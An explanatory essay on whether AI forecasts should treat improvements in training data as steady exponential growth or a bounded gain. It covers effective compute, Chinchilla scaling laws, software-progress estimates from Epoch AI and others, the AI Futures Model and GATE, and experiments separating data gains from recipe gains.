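# Should forecasts of AI progress treat better training data as steady growth or as a bounded gain?

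## What is effective compute, and where does training data enter it?

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by the efficiency of the software. Developers use more computing power each year, and better software lets them get more out of each unit of it. Forecasters fit a trend to the past growth of effective compute and extend it to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Better training data usually counts as part of the software.

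Forecasters mostly apply the measure to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the ones before it. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average prediction error, which researchers call the loss. Developers then adapt the model to conversation, coding and other work in further stages called post-training.

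### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, a simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

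Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built to test a scaling law. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

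E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on that kind of text, since no predictor can guess every next word. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the loss added by the model's limited size. The token term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Chinchilla had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) gives fitted constants from the Chinchilla work: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these constants, Gopher's parameter penalty is 0.052 and its token penalty is 0.251, for a predicted loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, for a predicted loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla's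 smaller size raises its loss by less than its additional training text lowers it, and it did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

D in this equation is the number of training tokens, so it is the same for a trillion tokens of textbooks as for a trillion tokens of spam. Data quality enters only through the fitted constants, which depend on the text the researchers used.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

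A model's performance rises with its training compute. A software improvement lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, which shifts the curve of performance against compute to the left. The compute multiplier is the size of that shift, so an improvement that halves the compute needed for a given score has a multiplier of 2.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. If a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, then after a 2× multiplier, a model that costs $5 million to train can do the same. He adds that companies rarely keep the savings and usually spend the full $10 million to get a better model.

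Measuring a multiplier takes two curves of score against compute, one for the reference method and one for the new method. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, measures multipliers this way. The researchers pick a score that the reference method reaches at a known amount of compute, find the smallest amount at which the new method reaches the same score, and divide the larger amount by the smaller.

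Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which software has become more efficient since a chosen reference date. If software has become ten times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount a developer would have needed to match that run with 2023 software.

The two factors must not overlap. Amodei's version of the multiplier includes better chips, which suits a calculation in dollars. In a calculation in FLOP, better chips already appear as more operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes another way to count a gain twice. A company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. Someone who counts this as a 1.5× software gain, and also counts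 all the extra operations the chips now perform, has included the same factor of 1.5 twice.

Because the factors multiply, forecasters find it easier to work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which add. One OOM is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of a thousand. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. If software contributes another 3× a year, a round figure close to one well-known estimate, effective compute grows 15× a year, or about 1.18 OOMs.

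| | Factor per year | OOMs per year | OOMs in five years | Factor in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 0.70 | 3.49 | 3,125× |
| Software | 3× | 0.48 | 2.39 | 243× |
| Effective compute | 15× | 1.18 | 5.88 | about 760,000× |

Software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute here, measured in orders of magnitude. A forecaster who misjudges how long the 3× software growth will last therefore gets a large part of the total wrong, and the error compounds each year.

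The same arithmetic applies to past progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2014 and 2023 training compute grew about a million-fold and software progress was worth a further factor of 22,000. Multiplied together, these give a gain in effective compute of about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude. The researchers calculated the 22,000 by compounding a yearly rate, and they note that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data.

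A single multiplier fully describes an improvement only if the whole curve shifts left by the same distance, but some improvements are worth more at larger scale. For example, Ho and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from the balance of parameters and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues recommended to Chinchilla's. The multiplier was 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and about 4 for models the size of PaLM, a much larger Google system. Part of what looks like steady software progress can therefore come from applying one old discovery at ever larger scale.

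### Three things called better data

People use "better data" for at least three different things, and they enter the calculation in different places.

Sometimes "better training data" means more tokens. Training compute already includes these, because D is one of the factors in 6ND, so doubling the tokens for a model of fixed size doubles the compute. A forecaster who also credited the extra tokens to software would count them twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to filling in its database of models, multiplies parameters by training examples and by the number of passes through them, so one trillion tokens read twice uses as much compute as two trillion read once. But Subramanyam and colleagues treat repetition as lowering the quality of a corpus. If fresh text does train a better model than repeated text, a count of operations cannot show the advantage, which is included in the software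 factor instead.

Data curation makes training tokens cleaner by removing some of the duplicates, spam and badly extracted pages that are common in text scraped from the web. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes more generally that two corpora of equal length can differ in how repetitive, varied, noisy and relevant they are. Training on either takes the same number of operations, so if the cleaner one gives a better model, the whole gain counts as software progress.

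Subramanyam and colleagues try to add data quality to the scaling law. They give each corpus a quality score between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully clean and representative, and treat a flawed corpus as if it were a smaller clean one. How much smaller depends on the kind of flaw. In the simplest model of noise, a trillion tokens with a quality of 0.9 are equivalent to 900 billion clean ones. If the flaws are wrong labels in a yes-or-no classification task, a corpus with a 10% error rate is equivalent to a clean one only 64% of its size, because wrong examples partly cancel right ones. They then trained small translation and language models on text with seven levels of added noise, and the loss varied with quality in a predictable way. Deliberately added noise is more regular than the noise found on the web, so the experiment supports the form of the relationship better than any particular number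 for real corpora.

The remaining meaning of better data is tokens closer to the tasks on which people test the model. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) defines high-quality data as data aligned with the tasks that developers care about or, more cynically, with the tests. Millidge compares Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with the later Qwen3 from Alibaba. Millidge says that their architectures and training setups are practically identical, but that Qwen3 does vastly better because it trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge bases this on experience in the field and says that the essay has no detailed evidence behind it. Qwen3 also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

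Task-like tokens also go into the software factor, but the multiplier they produce applies only to those tasks. In the extreme case, the training corpus contains the test itself, and the multiplier has nothing to do with general ability. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers put copies of a mathematics test into the training text of small models. Up to about ten copies barely changed the models' scores, but around a hundred raised them to the maximum. Some contaminated models reached a lower loss on the test than the scaling law predicts for training without the copies, even with infinite compute.

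To check for outright copying, *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on filtering web text, searched its corpus for questions from two standard tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, deleted the matches and trained a 7-billion-parameter model again. The model's performance did not fall, so copied questions are an unlikely explanation for the corpus's good results on those two tests. However, the check would not catch text that only resembles the questions in subject and style, and a filter that favors clear explanatory prose may well make a corpus both cleaner and more like an exam.

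The choice of measure therefore matters. Ho and colleagues judged models by how well they predict text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older news-based collection. The LessWrong post suggests that the benefits of better data probably show up in benchmarks and practical applications rather than in text prediction. If so, the same change of corpus could have a large multiplier when measured on exam questions and hardly any when measured on text prediction. Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by comparing the loss on each corpus, since a model may have a low loss simply because its text is easy to predict.

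### The residual and the question it raises

To estimate the software factor, forecasters usually take the total improvement in performance, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. The remainder includes anything that raises performance without raising the operation count, not just the new architectures and training methods that the name suggests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, for example, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. Ho also warns that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can look like an efficiency gain when the larger model's compute isn't counted.

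Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method could show that newer models needed fewer tokens to reach a given performance, but could not distinguish better tokens from algorithms that made better use of them. Millidge proposes modeling AI progress with separate terms for compute, algorithms and data.

In measuring past progress, a threefold gain counts the same whether it came from a better optimizer or a better spam filter. But the source matters to a forecast, because forecasters assume that whatever produced the gain will keep producing it. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes curating existing web text as using up a finite stock. If data supplied much of the residual, should forecasters keep extrapolating the residual at its past rate?

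On the steady view, forecasts should include a data term that grows by the same factor every year without limit. Developers have kept finding ways to improve their training data, and when one source of gains runs low they can turn to others, such as text written by paid experts or by AI models.

On the saturating view, the data term has a ceiling, and each year's gain shrinks as the term approaches it, because there is only so much junk to remove and good text to find. Software progress would then slow toward the rate that better architectures and training methods can sustain on their own, even if training compute kept growing at 5× a year.

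## How do existing forecasts treat data improvements?

The best-known forecasting models have no separate term for better data. Their builders estimate a single rate of software progress from past AI systems, which includes the gains from data, and project it forward. Most builders therefore treat data improvements much like steady growth, without arguing for that choice. An exception is *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI that puts a ceiling on software progress, although the ceiling applies to all software progress combined.

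### An exponential trend fitted to past models

The most influential estimate of software progress comes from Ho and colleagues, whose 22,000-fold gain appeared above. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its inputs become more effective over time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are growth rates. A newer model with N parameters performs like an older one with N_eff parameters, and its D training tokens do the work of D_eff older ones. The researchers call these quantities effective parameters and effective data. Putting them into the scaling law gives:

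L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. The parameter term and the token term shrink by fixed percentages each year, even if nobody builds a larger model or collects more text.

The researchers found the percentages by fitting about 90 versions of the equation to 231 language models and checking how well each version predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which they could not estimate well. It has a token exponent β of 0.040 and a yearly rate β_year of 0.036, so one year of progress reduces the token term by about 3.5%. Because the exponent is small, a developer using the older methods would need e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46, times as many tokens to get the same reduction, which means effective data grows 2.46× a year. The same calculation for parameters, with an exponent of 0.068 and a yearly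 rate of 0.004, gives growth of only 1.06×.

Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute grows by the product of the two factors, about 2.6× a year, which means it doubles roughly every nine months. After refitting the equation to many random resamples of the models, Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to growth of between 1.8× and 6.3× a year. The common statement that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls about 3× a year, comes from this estimate.

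If the fitted numbers are taken at face value, about 94% of software progress comes from the data side of the equation. The researchers attributed 16.8% of the improvement from a 2012 language model to GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and more text.

Neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so this isn't evidence that better text produced nearly all the gains. In the resamples, a higher value for one rate usually came with a lower value for the other, so the researchers could measure the total with some confidence but not the split. Effective data also rises when an algorithm learns more from the same text.

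The exponential shape is an assumption too. The researchers tried alternatives, including scaling exponents that change over time, but none in which gains approach a ceiling. They did test for a one-time change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, usually only slightly, but they warn that the test was too weak to rule out modest changes. Their data also includes no models from after 2023, so the fit can't show whether data gains have slowed since then.

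Ho and colleagues measured past progress, and they say future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or faster if investment grows. Their steady exponential term becomes a forecast only when someone extends the equation into the future. Ten more years at the fitted rate would make each token as useful as about 8,100 of today's, but the equation doesn't account for whether text can improve that much.

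### Faster estimates from test scores

Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding instead of text prediction. Individual tests are a poor guide to long trends because models soon get nearly everything right, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They could then compare two models that never took the same test by using other models whose tests overlapped with both.

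The next step was to separate compute from software:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b includes everything else. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should mostly reflect compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

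This number depends heavily on which Llama generation is used for the slope. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. When the researchers followed the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

Comparing models within a generation keeps changes in data out of the slope, but b includes any improvement in data from one generation to the next, along with better architectures and training methods. The researchers excluded distilled models because of the uncounted compute behind them. This removes one way developers improve training text, but gains from filtering and mixing web pages remain in b.

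If better data helps more on exam questions than on predicting Wikipedia, as section 1 suggested it might, estimates based on exam questions should be higher. They are, at six compared with three, but the ranges overlap widely and the two studies cover different periods, so the gap is weak evidence for that explanation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also made a forecast, by extending the trend in the best models' capability three years, to October 2028. That capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Software improvements alone, with training compute held fixed, added about 0.3 units a year, so more than half of the projected gain depends on software improving as fast as before. The researchers say that slower growth in compute or AI systems that speed up research could change the trend, but they do not mention a slowdown in data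 improvements.

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI cited earlier, Anson Ho surveyed the published estimates and found error bars spanning 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This guess is meant to cover post-training as well as pretraining, unlike the estimates in the two studies above.

Ho is suspicious of the published numbers. The 2024 equation assigned every developer the same software quality at any given date, although some plainly had better algorithms and data. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Part of the measured progress may also reflect larger training runs rather than the passage of time. However, Ho also cites a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later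 OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The later model does far better on MMLU, which implies software progress of 2× to 5× a year.

Over five years, software progress of 2× a year adds 1.5 OOMs of effective compute, 10× adds 5, and 50× adds 8.5. If training compute grows 5× a year, software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute at 3× a year and almost 60% at 10×, so the treatment of data matters more at higher rates. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the software gains. If so, 10× a year is mainly an estimate of how fast data has been improving. Ho gives it as a current rate and doesn't say how long it can last.

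### Data in step with algorithms

Scenario forecasts use effective compute to put dates on specific milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks these systems can complete, counted in human working time. The December 2025 version of the model extended the trend in those measurements to the task length that the forecasters thought an Automated Coder would need, then converted the result into a required amount of effective compute.

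They then simulated how quickly developers would get there through larger training runs and better software. Software improves through research, which requires coding labor from people and AI systems, computing power for experiments, and good judgment about which experiments to run. Gains become harder to find as software improves. In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress toward AI that can do almost everything people can.

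The forecasters list data, compute and labor among the inputs that cannot keep growing at their past rates forever, but they simulate only compute and labor. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, says that leaving out data amounts to implicitly assuming that any progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms and better data each multiply software efficiency by 1.73 a year, for a total of 3×. Under the assumption that data improves at the same rate as algorithms, if algorithmic progress slows to 1.3× a year, data progress does too, and the total drops to 1.7×. If AI systems take over much of the research and algorithms begin to improve 3× a year, so does data, for a total of 9×. A steady exponential term for data would instead keep growing at 1.73× a year whatever happened to research, and a saturating term would level off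 even if algorithms kept improving.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved it by hand to mid 2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. Lifland thinks data could be either more or less of a constraint than the model assumes, but guesses that modeling it would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Lifland does not divide the shift of about a year and a half between the two reasons, so the forecast has no separate number for the effect of data.

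Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data, one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI. This concern is about learning methods rather than the quality of the text. Kokotajlo doubts that developers need to overcome this limitation before AI greatly speeds up AI research.

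The group has revised its forecast twice in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid 2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland's early 2032 date was slightly sooner than the one in the December post. The forecasters had a new version of METR's measurements and results for several new models, and they now believed that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The revision more than cancelled Lifland's December adjustment, and none of the reasons the forecasters gave concerned data.

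In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead made larger changes to the model. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

They illustrate the second method with a simplified calculation in which uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the first half of 2028. Recent growth in uplift includes any contribution from better training data, so extending the trend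 assumes that data will keep contributing at the same pace or that something else will make up the difference.

The August version also accounts for the time developers need to retrain a model before they can benefit from new software, which makes very fast progress less likely. Its treatment of data did not change. Lifland repeats the December explanation almost word for word and still lists data bottlenecks among the main reasons for expecting an Automated Coder later than the model's forecast.

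### A ceiling on software as a whole

An older approach to forecasting uses the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI will need. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. According to AI Futures Project, the report's median date for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. *GATE* estimates the compute requirement in a similar way and adds a model of the economy. With its median parameters, it gives 2034 for AI that can do almost everything people can.

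*GATE* also contains an explicit limit on software. Its builders set software efficiency, S, to 1 at the start of 2025 and let it grow according to this rule:

growth rate of S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

S_max is the ceiling, and g is the rate at which software would improve if there were no ceiling. In the full model, g depends on research spending and on how hard further gains are to find. Because S starts at 1, the fraction is the share of the possible orders of magnitude that remain, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000× and software has improved 100×, two of the four orders of magnitude are left, so software improves at half of g.

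If g stays constant, the rule has a simple solution. After t years, software has gained

L × (1 − e^(−kt)) OOMs

where L is the ceiling in OOMs and k is the unlimited growth in OOMs per year divided by L. The table applies this formula to software that would otherwise improve 3× a year. The ceilings span the range that users of the model can choose.

| Ceiling on software | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
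|---|---|---|
| 50× | 19× | 39× |
| 10⁴ | 63× | 610× |
| 10⁵ | 79× | 1,190× |
| 10⁸ | 116× | 3,900× |
| None | 243× | 59,000× |

Even a ceiling of 100 million, which software never comes near, reduces the ten-year gain by a factor of 15, because growth starts to slow as soon as software begins to improve. A forecast in which software improves at full speed until just short of its limit would need a different formula.

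The builders call the height of the ceiling highly speculative. Their parameter table gives a default of 10⁴, while the accompanying text gives 10⁵. They offer three rough arguments for a value. First, they estimate that the smallest network and the least data that could sort the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, into their categories would require about 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly 10 OOMs less than a leading image classifier used. Second, they compare the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain might perform in 30 years with an estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for training an AI system of similar ability, a gap of 12 OOMs. Third, algorithms have already gained about 4 OOMs since 2014, and the builders think another 4 more likely than not.

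The defaults are close to the third argument's estimate and far below the other two. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an analysis of automated AI research, also allows for larger gains than the defaults do, with 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible efficiency improvement.

None of the three arguments addresses how much better training text could become. *GATE* says that it leaves out the availability and quality of data and reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. Yet its initial rate of software growth, about 2× a year, is based on historical estimates, and those of Ho and colleagues include gains from better data. Past improvements in data therefore raise the projected growth rate, but the model has no limit specific to data. A user who thinks good text is running out could choose a lower ceiling, but this would slow the gains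 from better architectures and training methods just as much.

| Forecast or estimate | Software progress | Treatment of data | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× a year | Part of effective data, together with better use of data | None |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× a year | Part of a single software term | None |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | About 10× a year | Part of the overall rate, probably the largest | None given |
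| AI Futures Project, 2025–2026 | Simulated from research inputs | Proportional to algorithmic progress; Lifland adjusts the date by hand | None specific to data |
| *GATE*, 2025 | About 2× a year at first, then slowing | Included in past growth rates but not modeled | 10⁴ or 10⁵ for all software |

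## How much of past software progress came from data?

None of the forecasts above directly measures data's share of software progress. In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, and proposed an experiment to test the claim.

Millidge credits data partly because few recent changes to models or training methods have, in Millidge's experience, made a large difference. The main exception was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this depends heavily on having good problems. Other changes, such as a newer optimizer called Muon, mattered much less than better training text (an optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training). Millidge also expects that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on more of the kind of text used for GPT-3, would have done substantially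 worse than GPT-4. No company released such a model, so outsiders tend to credit GPT-4's larger size and overlook its data.

Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labeled training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies. This spending shows that the buyers valued the data, but not how much compute the data saved them.

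Anson Ho finds the argument largely convincing in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At his best guess of 10× a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain. Distillation could explain part of it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute spent on the original. But Ho is not sure this explanation is sufficient, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress.

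Millidge proposes a test that holds compute fixed and trains models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on text from 2022 and on text from 2025. Millidge would bet heavily that the text makes a larger difference than the recipe.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Researchers ran a small experiment of this kind in 2026 and published it on Dwarkesh Patel's site. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one public model recipe (an architecture, optimizer and settings). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose builders filtered a much larger web scrape with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

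The researchers trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. They could not fairly compare losses across corpora, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0×, and moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×. Over six years, that is 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× a year for the model recipe. The gains are 1.08 and 0.57 orders of magnitude, so data supplied about 65% of their sum.

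The newer corpora are larger as well as cleaner, but their size probably had little effect on the result. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough text to avoid much repetition.

How closely the training data matched the test did matter. Models trained on The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions, computer code and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think that little of what a model learns from such material helps it answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on a test of legal or programming knowledge.

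The figure for models is the less certain of the two. A recipe's performance depends on its learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, and the researchers could tune this only to a limited extent. The runs were also tiny. Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Much research on models aims to keep very large training runs from failing, and it doesn't help runs too small to fail that way. For data, the experiment measures progress only in curating public text. It leaves out synthetic text and text written by paid experts, which Millidge emphasizes most, so data gains at AI companies could be larger.

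### Why the two gains do not multiply

The researchers concluded that the gains from recipes and corpora are mostly independent, so better text helps an old recipe about as much as a new one. They trained models on all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted a formula that predicts each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus to an overall average. The formula explains 88% of the variance in scores. Noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus make up the other 12%.

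If the compute multipliers were independent in the same way, they would multiply to about 44×. But when the researchers compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years.

Random error probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Even at the low ends of their one-standard-deviation ranges, the separate gains multiply to 26×, which is above the 20× high end of the range for the joint gain. The experiment also had small enough runs to detect a larger joint gain, since the smallest budget was a hundredth of the largest.

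The gains in score can add up even if the compute multipliers don't multiply together. On a graph of score against compute, a gain in score is the vertical distance between two curves, and a compute multiplier is the horizontal distance.

Suppose an old recipe trained on old text scores 30 points at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 38 at 10¹⁸ and 42 at 10¹⁹, with straight lines in between when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Better text adds 4 points at every budget, and a better recipe adds another 4. With either improvement alone, a model reaches 42 points at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the old combination scored 38, so the compute multiplier is 10×. With both, it reaches 42 where the old combination scored 34, which is halfway between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP on the logarithmic scale. The combined multiplier is therefore about 32×, less than the 100× obtained by multiplying the two separate multipliers, even though the score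 gains add exactly.

When scores add, the multipliers multiply only if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The joint multiplier is smaller than the product of the separate multipliers if the curve flattens at larger budgets, as in the example, and larger if the curve steepens. The 49-pair grid can't show which shape applies because it covers a single budget. It also has only one run per pairing.

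Because of the shortfall, data's share of the joint gain depends on which improvement comes first. Suppose both separate gains are relative to the 2019 pair. If better text comes first, it gives 12× and leaves 1.25× for the newer recipe, so data's share is 92%, measured in orders of magnitude. If the newer recipe comes first, it gives 3.7× and leaves about 4× for the text, so data's share is 52%. The average of the two orders is 72%.

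Forecasts that multiply a data term by an algorithm term have the same problem. Multiplying the separate rates gives software progress of 1.87× a year, or 23× over five years, while the joint rate gives 9.5× over the same period. The error also affects forecasts in which data stops improving. Dividing the joint rate by the data rate implies that better recipes alone would contribute 1.04× a year, but when the experiment measured recipes directly, the rate was 1.24×.

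### Progress measured by loss

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, seem to leave much less of the progress for data to explain. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 by measuring individual innovations. They trained a small model using the Transformer, a 2017 architecture that almost all current language models use. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

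Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, part of the calculation inside each layer, had a multiplier of only 1.17×. Moving a step called normalization earlier in each layer gave 1.87×, one of the larger gains. No single change had a multiplier as high as 4×.

The researchers found much larger gains in changes that matter more at larger scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, and fitted a curve to each:

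L − E = A × C^(−α)

L − E is the avoidable part of the loss, and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. With these exponents, the Transformer's compute multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.9 each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. So building larger models looks like software progress when LSTMs are the reference, as with the switch to Chinchilla's balance.

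In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 6,930× of the 22,000× to changes they could identify, none of them improvements in data, which left a factor of 3.2 unexplained. Scale-dependent changes, chiefly the switch to Transformers and the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens, made up 89% of the identified gain in orders of magnitude. A revision in November 2026 lowered the identified gain to 3,360×, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. If better data explained the whole remainder, it would account for 12% of the total in orders of magnitude with the original figure and 19% with the revised one.

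Those shares depend on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho notes that the researchers inferred gains at 10²³ FLOP from experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸. In a sensitivity test, the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the identified gains ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The low figure would leave 38% of the total unexplained, and the high one exceeds the total gain they set out to explain.

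Even a precise estimate of the remainder would not put a limit on how much data contributes to a model's abilities. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web corpus, C4, so they did not compare datasets. The total they tried to explain also measures progress in text prediction, which better training data may hardly improve.

Worked mathematics problems, for example, can teach a model to solve similar problems without making it much better at predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article. Removing spam from the training text can even make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text, some of which is spam. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still beats the much more capable Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 and predicting internet spam, but nobody tests for these skills.

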